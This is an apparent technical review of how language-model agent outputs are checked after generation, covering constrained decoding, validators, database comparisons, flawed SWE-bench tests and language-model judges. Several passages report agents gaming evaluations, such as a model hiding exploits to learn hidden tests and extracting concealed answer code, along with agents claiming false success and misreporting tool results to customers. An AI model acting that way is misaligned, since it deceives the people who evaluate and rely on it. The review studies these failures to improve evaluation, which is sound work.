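# Inspecting the outputs of language-model agents after generation: methods, evidence and limits

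## How inspection differs from intervening in generation

A language-model agent works on a task in several steps. At each step it calls a tool that reads or changes its environment, such as a set of files or a database, and then reads the result. One attempt at a task is a run. The record of a run is its trajectory, which contains the agent's thoughts, its actions, the results of those actions and the final reply. Agents make mistakes, and developers can look for them by inspection, which means examining what a model has already produced without changing how it produced it. Intervention, by contrast, changes the output while the model is still producing it.

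A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position, it computes hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers passed from layer to layer, and converts the last of them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. A program outside the model can alter the hidden states or the probabilities, discard a token after it is picked, or change the text that the model reads next. These are interventions because everything the model writes afterwards depends on them. Inspection starts from text or stored activations, such as hidden states, that already exist. *Personal LLM Agents* (Li, Wen et al., 2024), a survey of assistants that work with a user's own data and devices, likewise defines inspection as working on results already generated, without interfering with generation.

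### Constrained decoding and the phone call

In constrained decoding a developer supplies a grammar or a schema that describes every acceptable output. At each step the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output and sets the probability of all others to zero. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and draws from what is left. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write π(z) for the model's own probability of token z and α for the total probability of all permitted tokens, which they call the feasible mass. The decoder then draws from

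q(z) = π(z) / α for permitted tokens, and q(z) = 0 for the rest.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one is log(1/α), where α is the probability the model originally gave to the permitted tokens. The mask changes almost nothing when α is close to 1, but a great deal when α is small.

Li and colleagues describe the kind of failure that masking addresses. An assistant has to start a phone call by writing "CALL" and a number, but it writes a sentence announcing that it will make the call. The sentence has the right meaning, but the phone does nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.7 for "I", 0.2 for "CALL" and 0.1 for "Sorry". The grammar permits only "CALL", so α is 0.2, the mask raises the probability of "CALL" from 0.2 to 1, and the distortion at this step is log 5, about 1.6 nats. The phone gets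 its command, but nobody reading the output can tell that the model gave other tokens four-fifths of the probability. The 0.1 on "Sorry" may also have mattered, because if the contact list has no number for this person, a model committed to "CALL" still has to fill the slot with digits.

A validator checks the model's output after the model has written it freely. Seven times in ten the output is a sentence beginning with "I", which the validator rejects, so there is no command to run. The rejected sentence still shows whether the model was about to place the call or to apologise. If the developer retries with a new random seed each time, it takes five attempts on average to get an output that begins with "CALL", and the chance of getting one within three attempts is slightly less than half.

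Masking can recover a correct output, but it can also produce one that is valid in form and wrong in content. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of both from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. In one, the model wrote prose instead of a call, and constraining the output recovered the correct call. In others, the constrained output satisfied the schema, but the official scorer rejected it because some argument values were wrong.

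Masking also changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose the grammar also permits "TEXT", and the model gives "CALL" and "TEXT" a probability of 0.2 each. After "CALL", the model puts 0.9 of its probability on permitted continuations; after "TEXT", only 0.1. Without masking, the model produces a valid call with probability 0.18 and a valid text message with probability 0.02, so a developer who generates freely and discards invalid outputs gets calls 90% of the time. Masking produces each command half the time, because the decoder renormalises at the first token, before the low probability of a valid continuation after "TEXT" can have any effect. Reddy and colleagues state the general rule that masking divides the probability of each valid sequence by the product of the feasible masses along its path, and so favours sequences whose path was improbable to begin with.

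### Steering and guided search

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states during generation. A researcher first looks for a direction v in the states of some layer, for instance by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. At each generation step, a program then replaces the hidden state h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the shift, and the later layers compute from the shifted state. Li and colleagues cite work that found directions of "truthfulness" in intermediate layers and moved activations along them to improve the answers.

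Steering changes the probabilities of tokens but doesn't rule any out. If a vector's only effect in the phone call were to multiply the weight of "CALL" by 3.5, the probability of "CALL" would rise from 0.2 to 0.47, equal to that of "I", and more than half of the outputs would still be useless to the phone. A real vector will also change the probabilities of tokens that nobody meant to affect.

Guided decoding uses a learned model to score unfinished text. The scorer may be a process reward model, which rates individual steps of reasoning, or a value model, which estimates how well a partial text is likely to end. In a search, the decoder extends several partial texts, scores them and continues from the best. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single tokens. A small network trained on the model's hidden states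 estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe given the prompt and the text so far. The decoder draws candidate tokens one at a time, computes V for the text extended by each, and accepts the first candidate for which V reaches a threshold c. If none of K candidates reaches c, it takes the one with the highest V.

An older family of methods multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), which changes every step slightly. Einbinder and colleagues use a hard threshold, which leaves a step unchanged when its tokens pass, so they can bound how many safe responses the filter disturbs. If p is the model's own chance of answering a prompt safely, the share of safe responses disturbed is at most c/(1−c) times the average of (1−p)/p over prompts with safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the bound is 4.8%. The proof assumes the true V and doesn't hold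 for a trained estimate, so they calibrate the threshold on a held-out set of safe responses.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 500 prompts for each setting, the filter gave a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than three other steering methods and stayed closer to the unsteered text. On responses that were initially unsafe, it did about as well as the other methods. One weakness is that the same Llama model labeled the scorer's training data for safety and gave the final verdicts, so the scorer may have learned that model's errors.

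### Masking compared with checking afterwards

Inspection and intervention require different access to the model. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box methods, which use only prompts and responses, grey-box methods, which also use information such as output probabilities, and white-box methods, which use internal states. A validator is a black-box method. Masking changes the output probabilities, so read access is not enough, and the developer must either run the decoder or rely on a provider that enforces schemas. Steering requires write access to hidden states. A customer of a closed hosted model can therefore validate any output and mask where the provider offers it, but cannot steer.

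Masking guarantees the form of an output if the grammar is right and the output runs to its end, but this also depends on the implementation. When *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) passed its schemas to the providers of three hosted models for enforcement, the share of outputs that passed the JSON check rose for two Gemini models and fell for GPT-5.4, from 86.9% to 80.8%. A validator guarantees that no output that fails its tests gets through, which sometimes means there is no output at all. However, its tests can cover requirements that masking can't enforce. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) has the decoder enforce the requirements that can be applied token by token, and leaves those that depend on the finished artefact to a later check. For example, a grammar can require ten digits, or even a number from the contact list, but something else has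 to check that the number belongs to the person the user meant.

Studies disagree on whether constrained decoding slows generation. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that it can speed up generation by 50%, whereas *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured substantial overhead on each inference even with an optimised implementation. The result depends on the schema and on the software that computes the masks. Validating a finished JSON object takes almost no compute, but rejecting it wastes the compute used to generate it.

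### What the experiments found

Experiments that compare masked with free generation disagree, in large part because they use different measures of success. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 synthetic problems each and asked for answers in JSON, once through the prompt alone and once with a schema enforced at every token. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share with a correct answer from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, some of the correct answers in the free condition were in malformed JSON, which a validator would have discarded. If only correct answers in valid JSON count, the success rate was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it.

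The failures differ much more. In free generation, 49.5% of the outputs were valid but wrong, and another 38.5% were malformed, which a validator would have stopped. Under the schema, 88.9% were valid but wrong and none were malformed, so a format check would have stopped nothing. Ray's figures imply that about a fifth of the malformed outputs and about a fifth of the valid ones contained the right answer, so malformed output was not itself a sign of a wrong answer. But a system can detect malformed output and then retry it or hand it to a person.

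Ray's starkest result comes from giving Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to create a calendar entry, with and without an enforced schema. All the outputs were valid objects in both conditions, but 91.5% were correct under free generation and 48.0% under the schema. Of the 104 incorrect entries under the schema, 102 were wrong only in the duration field. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry of 180 minutes. This narrow pattern suggests a bad interaction between one model, one schema and one decoder more than a general loss of competence. SmolLM2, another of the three small models, became more accurate under the schema in the main experiment, and its accuracy changed with the serving software.

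*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) measures how often a model declines to call a tool when no tool fits. Lee tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in English and Korean on 200 queries, each in one version with a suitable tool among ten candidates and one version without. The models either generated freely with up to 256 tokens, generated freely but were cut off after the first line, or used a decoder restricted to the ten tool names and "None", so they could always decline. Compared with the 256-token condition, the restricted decoder lowered the rate of correct declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, by 29.5 points in the worst case, and clearly raised it in none. It improved correct tool selection in all six, but this is a poor trade-off for a router that must sometimes call no tool.

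The middle condition shows why a two-way comparison can mislead. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut after one line lowered correct declining by 20.0 points, and the restriction to permitted names raised it by 19.5. A study with only the two outer conditions would have reported a loss of half a point. Most of the recovery came from making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 wrong responses that the restriction turned into correct refusals had contained no readable answer. Lee also recorded how much probability the mask removed from the first token. Below about 0.48, this amount did not predict the penalty on an item, but above that the penalty rose steeply. The invented phone call, at 0.8, is well within the range where the penalty rises steeply.

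By contrast, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding* that constraints can improve accuracy. They tested open models while holding the prompt and the required format fixed. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of several names. It first wrote a draft without constraints, and a second model then extracted the answer, with or without a mask. Masking raised accuracy for all six models in this comparison, for example from 60.7% to 66.1% with drafts by Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% with drafts by Qwen3.5-9B. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from what they call validity constraints, which put knowledge about the answer into the schema, such as the fact that it has exactly four letters. Forcing the model to open its reasoning with a set phrase had mixed effects and lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

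Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the format and the preceding reasoning stay fixed and the grammar allows that answer. This holds because masking divides the probability of the correct answer by a product of feasible masses, none of which exceeds 1. But the theorem compares masking with a single free attempt in which an invalid output counts as wrong, so it does not cover rejecting an invalid output and trying again. In the example with "CALL" and "TEXT", masking raises the probability of a valid call from 0.18 to 0.5, while rejecting invalid outputs and retrying until one passes raises it to 0.9.

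The condition about fixed reasoning explains much of the remaining conflict. Reddy and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and scored only the answers. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. Adding the mask lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. They attribute this to renormalisation when the feasible mass is low. However, the schema in their worked example has only one field, for the final answer, and a mask enforcing such a schema also leaves the model no room to work through the problem. The experiment cannot separate these two causes without a condition like Lee's middle one.

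When outputs counted as correct only if they were also valid, masking raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 7.5% with prompting to 15.2%, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 91.1% to 86.4%. On FOLIO, where the output has to be a formula of first-order logic, prompting alone never got above 1%, while masking reached 15% to 23%.

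Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft, then apply the mask to a second text written with the draft in view. On GSM8K this raised the smallest model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The second text requires extra tokens. Nguyen and colleagues report that a separate formatting pass nearly doubles the usual token count, and they describe a variant that lets the model reason freely and applies the mask for the final answer, which adds fewer than 15 tokens.

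Enforcing a schema appears to have little effect on content for larger hosted models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, on 115 items per model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared open models on BFCL and found no change for the Llama and Mistral checkpoints, which already wrote valid calls every time. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. These results suggest that about two-thirds of the newly valid calls were still wrong. *Brief Is Better* (2026) reports errors that remain after a mask has ruled out invented function names. Without prior reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model picked a real but wrong function in 24.5% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 9.5%. Developers who use masking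 therefore still need to check content.

### A test for the boundary

A method is inspection if, for every input and random seed, removing it would leave every token of the output unchanged. This test settles most disputes over classification. It has to cover every input and seed because an intervention can leave some outputs unchanged. The schema changed nothing for a model that already wrote valid calls, and the filter of Einbinder and colleagues leaves most safe responses unchanged. Both are still interventions because they would change the output on other inputs.

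A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, counts as inspection if its score is only logged. Einbinder and colleagues use the score from such a classifier to decide which token the decoder keeps, so their method intervenes in generation, even though the same classifier could be used for inspection.

Best-of-N selection, in which the model produces N complete runs and a verifier (a program or model that scores them) picks one, is harder to classify. It counts as inspection because, although the verifier changes what the user receives, every run would have contained the same tokens without it. A token filter also picks from several candidates, but it picks single tokens during generation, and each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next. With agents, each run also needs its own copy of the environment, because if the second run starts in a database that the first has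 altered, the runs are no longer independent.

A retry can be inspection or intervention, depending on what the model receives for the second attempt. In both cases, the checker only inspects the first attempt and leaves it unchanged. If the second attempt starts from the original prompt with a new seed, the procedure is sequential best-of-N selection. If the prompt now includes the error message, the checker influences the second attempt, and the retry is an intervention. A checker can also influence later generation without showing the model an error message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that first verifies whether a failed action took effect, retries at most once if it did not, and resolves unclear states without showing them to the model. The wrapper leaves the tokens of the original call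 unchanged but may change the result that the agent reads next, and the run can diverge from that point.

A critic that interrupts a run stops being an inspector at the moment of the interruption, whether it sends advice or just stops the agent. Until then it was only reading. Xie and colleagues found in a pilot study of two models that most unsafe outputs were detectable within roughly the first quarter of the text. This is a reason to want such interruptions, though whether they help in practice is a separate question. A monitor that notices the problem that early but lets the model finish is still inspecting.

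A check on a tool call before execution inspects the call, but it can also intervene in the run. It only inspects the call because the call is already complete when the check begins and will not change. If the check approves the call, the run continues as it would have without the check. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result, which is an intervention in the run. A report on such a system should therefore state separately how well the check recognises bad calls and how the agent behaves after a refusal, because that behaviour depends on the agent as much as on the check.

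The survey by Li and colleagues does not follow its own definition consistently. It lists constrained generation under inspection, as the remedy for the unusable phone command, and cites two methods. One generates text by simulating Langevin dynamics, a kind of guided random search over whole sequences. The other repeatedly proposes a change to a sentence and tests whether the changed sentence meets the constraints. In both, the constraints shape the text. The survey also places activation shifting under inspection, in a passage on intermediate features, although shifting activations during inference alters every later computation. It places SelfCheckGPT under improvement, although that method compares several finished answers to the same question and changes no token in any of them. The survey seems to have grouped methods by the problem they address, putting anything to do with format under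 verification and anything to do with hidden states under feature analysis. By the test above, constrained generation and activation shifting are interventions, and SelfCheckGPT is an inspection method.

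## Checking outputs against rules, tests and the state of the environment

The validator in the phone-call example can reject a sentence where a command was required, but it can't check whether the number belongs to the right person. A program can check more than form by reading the whole trajectory, running the code that an agent wrote, or comparing the environment after the run with what it should contain. In each case someone has to specify in advance what counts as correct, and errors or gaps in that specification make the verdict less reliable.

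### From a single tool call to the final database

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives an airline example that can illustrate most of these checks. A customer asks an agent to move booking 123 to 7 March. Rebooking is free within 24 hours and costs $50 after that. The agent should look up the booking, tell the customer about the fee, wait for them to agree and then call the update tool.

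A schema check covers a single tool call. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a check at every step while training agents in Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 small synthetic applications, each with a database and an average of about 35 tools. Each call had to name a tool that the application offers, and its arguments had to be well-formed JSON that fits the tool's schema. A check like this catches an update call with no booking number, but it misses a call that moves the booking to the wrong valid date, because the schema doesn't specify which date the customer wanted. Ending each training run at its first format error cut the average run time by about 27%.

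A rule over the trajectory checks the order of events. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from BMW and Amazon Web Services for writing such rules. The software records each turn of a conversation as a trace, with a timed entry for every significant operation, such as a model call or a tool use. A developer then writes assertions about the trace, as in ordinary software testing, and a failed assertion stops the release of a new version. For the airline, an assertion could require a message from the customer between the agent's offer and the update. This catches an agent that changes the booking without asking, but not one that says the change is free, gets a yes and then charges $50, because the events are still in the right order. Kohl and colleagues also replace the model with a mock, which returns prepared replies, so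 that a test gives the same result every time. Such a test checks the software around the model and provides no evidence about what the real model would write.

Unit tests check code by running it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how they are used in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. Others already pass and should continue to pass, which catches patches that fix the issue but break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. These tests can't show how the agent arrived at its patch, so an agent that copies the expected answer from a hidden file will also pass.

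A state comparison checks the environment after the run ends. In tau-bench, an agent for an airline or a shop talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, and a program compares the final database with the required one. This catches an agent that announces a new travel date without calling the update tool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the successor benchmark, tau2-bench, to study false success, in which an agent fails a task but reports that it has completed it. The benchmark suits this purpose because the database labels do not depend on the agent's wording. A state comparison can't detect a fault that leaves the database correct, such as correctly charging a $50 fee but telling the customer there was no fee.

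Wang and colleagues print the full code of one state comparison, for the task of adding the song "Blinding Lights" to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The program opens copies of the database from before and after the run, finds the playlist by its name and owner and the song by its title and artist, and lists the playlist's tracks in both copies. It reports any tracks that appear only in the second copy, and it sets a flag to true if the song is in the second list but not the first. The program reads only the tables that matter for the task, so its report would be the same if the agent also deleted another playlist. If the song was already in the playlist before the run, the flag would be false even if the agent rightly left it alone.

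### Wrong checks and incomplete checks

A check is wrong if it rejects a run that does what the task requires, which raises the false-alarm rate, the share of correct runs that the check flags. It is incomplete if it accepts a run that does not do what the task requires, which lowers recall, the share of faulty runs that the check flags. Fixing a wrong check means loosening a condition, while fixing an incomplete one means adding a condition, so the two fixes can conflict. If a developer makes the playlist check more complete by comparing every table, for example, it may then reject runs for harmless changes, such as an updated timestamp.

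Rules can be wrong in the same way as state comparisons. Wang and colleagues required every multi-turn run to include at least one successful tool call besides the initial request for a list of tools. An agent that correctly concludes that no tool fits will break this rule. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model's score on the hallucination tests of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They suspect the format reward caused the drop because it penalises refusals. However, the scores of the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models changed by less than half a point, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

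Cao and colleagues describe a tau-bench run whose check was both wrong and incomplete. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket, which the policy did not allow. The agent correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance. It then offered to sell her a new ticket for the date she needed, and she accepted. The benchmark's written assertions for this task only require that the agent not cancel or change the old reservation, and a new booking violates neither. But the score also depends on a comparison of the whole database, which fails the run if anything has changed. The run passed only because the simulated customer put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as her yes, so the agent never had a turn in which to make the booking. If it had booked the ticket, it would have scored zero. Earlier, the agent had tried to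 transfer her to a human after she had said she would accept this "under no circumstances", and no part of the check covered that.

### Wrong tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove wrong tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of those 500, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

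In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require implementation details that the task doesn't specify. For example, one task is to make a tool that draws class diagrams read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails before its behaviour is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests cover functionality that the description doesn't mention. In one case, the original developers fixed three faults in a mathematical routine with one change, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had miscellaneous problems.

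The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where wrong tests are most likely to turn up. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%; the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Besides lowering scores, a wrong test therefore favours a model trained on the original solution over one that solves the problem from the description.

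OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI withdrew the advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would be roughly 220. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company explains that tests from real projects tend to be too strict because they were written to verify one particular change. OpenAI has an interest in how benchmarks rate its models, but a separate audit also found faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15 to 24%, some of them because the tests expect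 the original class names word for word.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that overly strict tests are not the only problem. The Decoder reports that the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that failed all of them could score no more than 70%. The best models must therefore be passing at least a third of the broken tasks, either because some faults make tasks too easy or because the models guess or remember what the tests check for.

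### Rule violations in runs that pass

Cao and colleagues studied the opposite fault, incomplete checks, on tau-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task in the airline and retail domains. GPT-5 then served as the judge. It received the policy, the task's reference solution and the full transcript, and gave a verdict of 0 or 1 on each of six questions, naming the turn where any error occurred. Four questions concern integrity:

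- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy;
- whether its statements about the policy were true;
- whether it did what it claimed to have done;
- whether the data it reported matched the results of its tools.

The other two cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. Cao and colleagues multiply the benchmark's own result, also 0 or 1, by all six verdicts, so one violation turns a pass into a failure.

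| Agent and domain | Passed the benchmark | Passed with no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, the stricter measure reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral. It also lowers measured consistency. GPT-5 passed all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but passed all four without a violation on only 24%.

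Two cases show what the database comparison missed. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation. As the benchmark required, the agent looked up her profile, which listed her as regular, and left the database unchanged. But its handover note to a human colleague described her as a Gold member, which could have led the colleague to grant benefits she wasn't entitled to. In the other, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that the second one left at 5 pm, when the tool had returned 23:00. Kimi also switched the refund to a gift card without asking when the customer's chosen method failed.

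The percentages depend on how reliable the judge is. People checked a random sample of 150 errors that the judge had flagged and confirmed 134. For two types of error that involve an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program compared the agent's actions with the expected ones and confirmed 215 of 238. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark but in which the judge had found a violation, and they agreed with the judge on 124. These checks covered only flagged errors, so they support the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but don't measure its recall. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and had the best results. Its lead may well be real, because it had the highest success rate before any judging, but if it overlooked its own violations, reading the flagged runs would not reveal them.

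The range of 27 to 78% also counts minor and serious errors alike. A run fails the stricter measure if the agent says that basic-economy tickets can't be modified and omits the exception for cabin upgrades, or if it charges $209 after the customer agreed to $69. The share of failed runs also depends on the number of rules. If a policy had 20 independent rules and an agent followed each of them 95% of the time, only 36% of its runs would be free of violations. Percentages from different audits are therefore hard to compare. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on tau2-bench. Its tool, AgentPex, checks for violations such as missing confirmations and failure to use a mandatory tool. One of AgentPex's scores separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. AUROC is the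 chance that a random failed run gets a more suspicious score than a random successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. The result suggests that following the procedure and reaching the right result are related but distinct.

Programs can detect some of these violations without a judge. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a run as a valid success if the final result passes and the log contains no forbidden change that took effect. Blocked attempts don't count against the agent. This rule would disqualify a successful run that included a harmful action along the way, but it wouldn't catch the false note about Gold membership, because writing the note didn't change the database.

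### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

When evaluators read the trajectories and find that some passes are not genuine, how they count those passes can affect the measurement more than anything else. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had to decide this in June 2026 when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained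 the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If METR leaves the runs out, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

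The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task by permitted means. This may understate what the model can do, since a run that cheated provides no evidence on whether an honest attempt would have worked. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a pass by any means. Leaving out the runs that cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. The first two estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR found, because any that it missed still counts as success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

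METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

### Combining programs with judges

The measure that Cao and colleagues use is one way to combine a program with a judge. The judge can fail a run that the program passed, but it cannot reverse a failure. It can therefore catch problems that an incomplete check misses, but it cannot correct a check that wrongly fails a run. If the agent had sold the new ticket to the customer with the family emergency, the database comparison would have failed the run, and the judge could not have changed that result.

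Wang and colleagues let the judge overrule the program, whether the program's results point to success or failure. For each task, a program compares the databases before and after the run and returns what it found, along with written criteria for success and failure. GPT-5 reads this report and the trajectory, then chooses between "Completed", "Partially Completed", "Agent Error" and "Environment Error". Its prompt includes a warning that the program's results may be empty or inaccurate, which is reasonable because a language model wrote both the applications and the checking programs. In a sample of 100 applications, one reviewing model found bugs in 74%, and about 4% of training runs had an environment error.

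They describe three cases. In the first, an agent had to retrieve and summarise the bids on an auction item, and the program and the judge agreed that it succeeded. In the second, an agent tried to create a routine and encountered a fault in the environment. The database was the same before and after, so a program that looked for a new record would have reported a failure. The trajectory showed an "idempotent" success, meaning the operation could succeed without changing anything further, and the judge marked the task completed. In the third, a misleading tool error caused an agent to duplicate an existing event and add a session to the duplicate. Each later call succeeded, so a judge with only the trajectory could easily have accepted the run. The program's report showed that the original event had not changed, and the judge rejected the run.

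In both the second and third cases, the program reports that the record is unchanged, and the judge has to work out from the trajectory whether that is a problem. No fixed rule settles this, and a judge that is free to accept an unchanged record can also accept one that should have changed. Three chosen examples do not show how often the judge is right.

The main quantitative evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with rewards from a judge alone, a program alone or both, and compared the resulting agents on three benchmarks. The combination was best or tied for best on every measure. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate on tau2-bench was 31.0% after training with the judge alone, 29.5% with the program alone and 39.0% with both. The judge alone beat the program alone in 8 of 12 comparisons, which contradicts the paper's statement that the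 judge alone gave the weakest results. Some of the combination's advantage may come from its scoring scale, because it awarded 0.1 for partial completion, whereas the program alone could award only 1 or 0.

The judge adds only about $1.80 to the cost of a training step of up to 1,024 runs, but it makes the verdict less repeatable than a program's alone would be. Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 trajectories five times each, with the program's report in view. GPT-5.1's five verdicts on whether the task was completed all agreed for 90.8% of the trajectories, compared with 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for Qwen3.5. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake five times.

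## Language models as judges of an agent's work

A program can check only the conditions that someone has written down for it. Cao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge the rest, such as whether an agent told a customer the truth about the policy. Such a judge needs no new program for each task, but what it can detect depends on how a developer sets it up, and above all on what the developer shows it.

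### Setting up a judge

The developer of a judge chooses what the model is shown, what it is told to do, its output format and a threshold. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares two set-ups of the same model as a judge of how an agent handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. In the first, the model is given the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and is told to judge whether the reply resolves the request. In the second, it is also given every thought, tool call and tool result, and is told to check each step. Both prompts contain the same eight-point procedure and the same list of fault types. A JSON schema makes the model write its reasoning, then its verdict, and finally a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

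The developer also has to decide which parts of the view, the material from a run that the judge receives, count as evidence. An agent may write in its thoughts that it selected the cheapest hotel when the screen shows otherwise. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate graphical interfaces, the judge must list what is visible in the screenshots before deciding whether the task succeeded. The agent's thoughts don't count as evidence unless the same information appears on the screen.

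The threshold turns the judge's output into a decision. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study of false success on tau2-bench, derives a suspicion score from the verdict and its confidence. A judge that answers "completed" with confidence 0.9 gives the run a score of 0.1, and a judge that answers "not completed" with the same confidence gives it 0.9. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the runs, so a judge with a good AUROC can still flag far too many runs if the threshold is too low.

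### Faults that the view hides

Suppose an agent refunds the correct amount but never checks whether the customer is eligible. Its reply is word for word the same as that of an agent that did check. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart, for these reasons:

1. The judge's verdict depends only on its input, which consists of the instruction and the view, and on chance in sampling that is unrelated to the run.
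2. The instruction is the same for both runs.
3. The fault leaves the view unchanged.
4. Both runs therefore give the judge the same input, and the same input gives each possible verdict the same probability.

If the judge flags the correct run with probability 0.4, it also flags the faulty run with probability 0.4. A larger model or a better prompt may change the probability, but it will still be the same for both runs.

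The first premise is false for a judge that can query the database, because its verdict depends on more than the text it was given. The third premise has to be checked for each kind of fault, because some faults may appear in the text the judge is given. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong amount may well state that amount in its reply.

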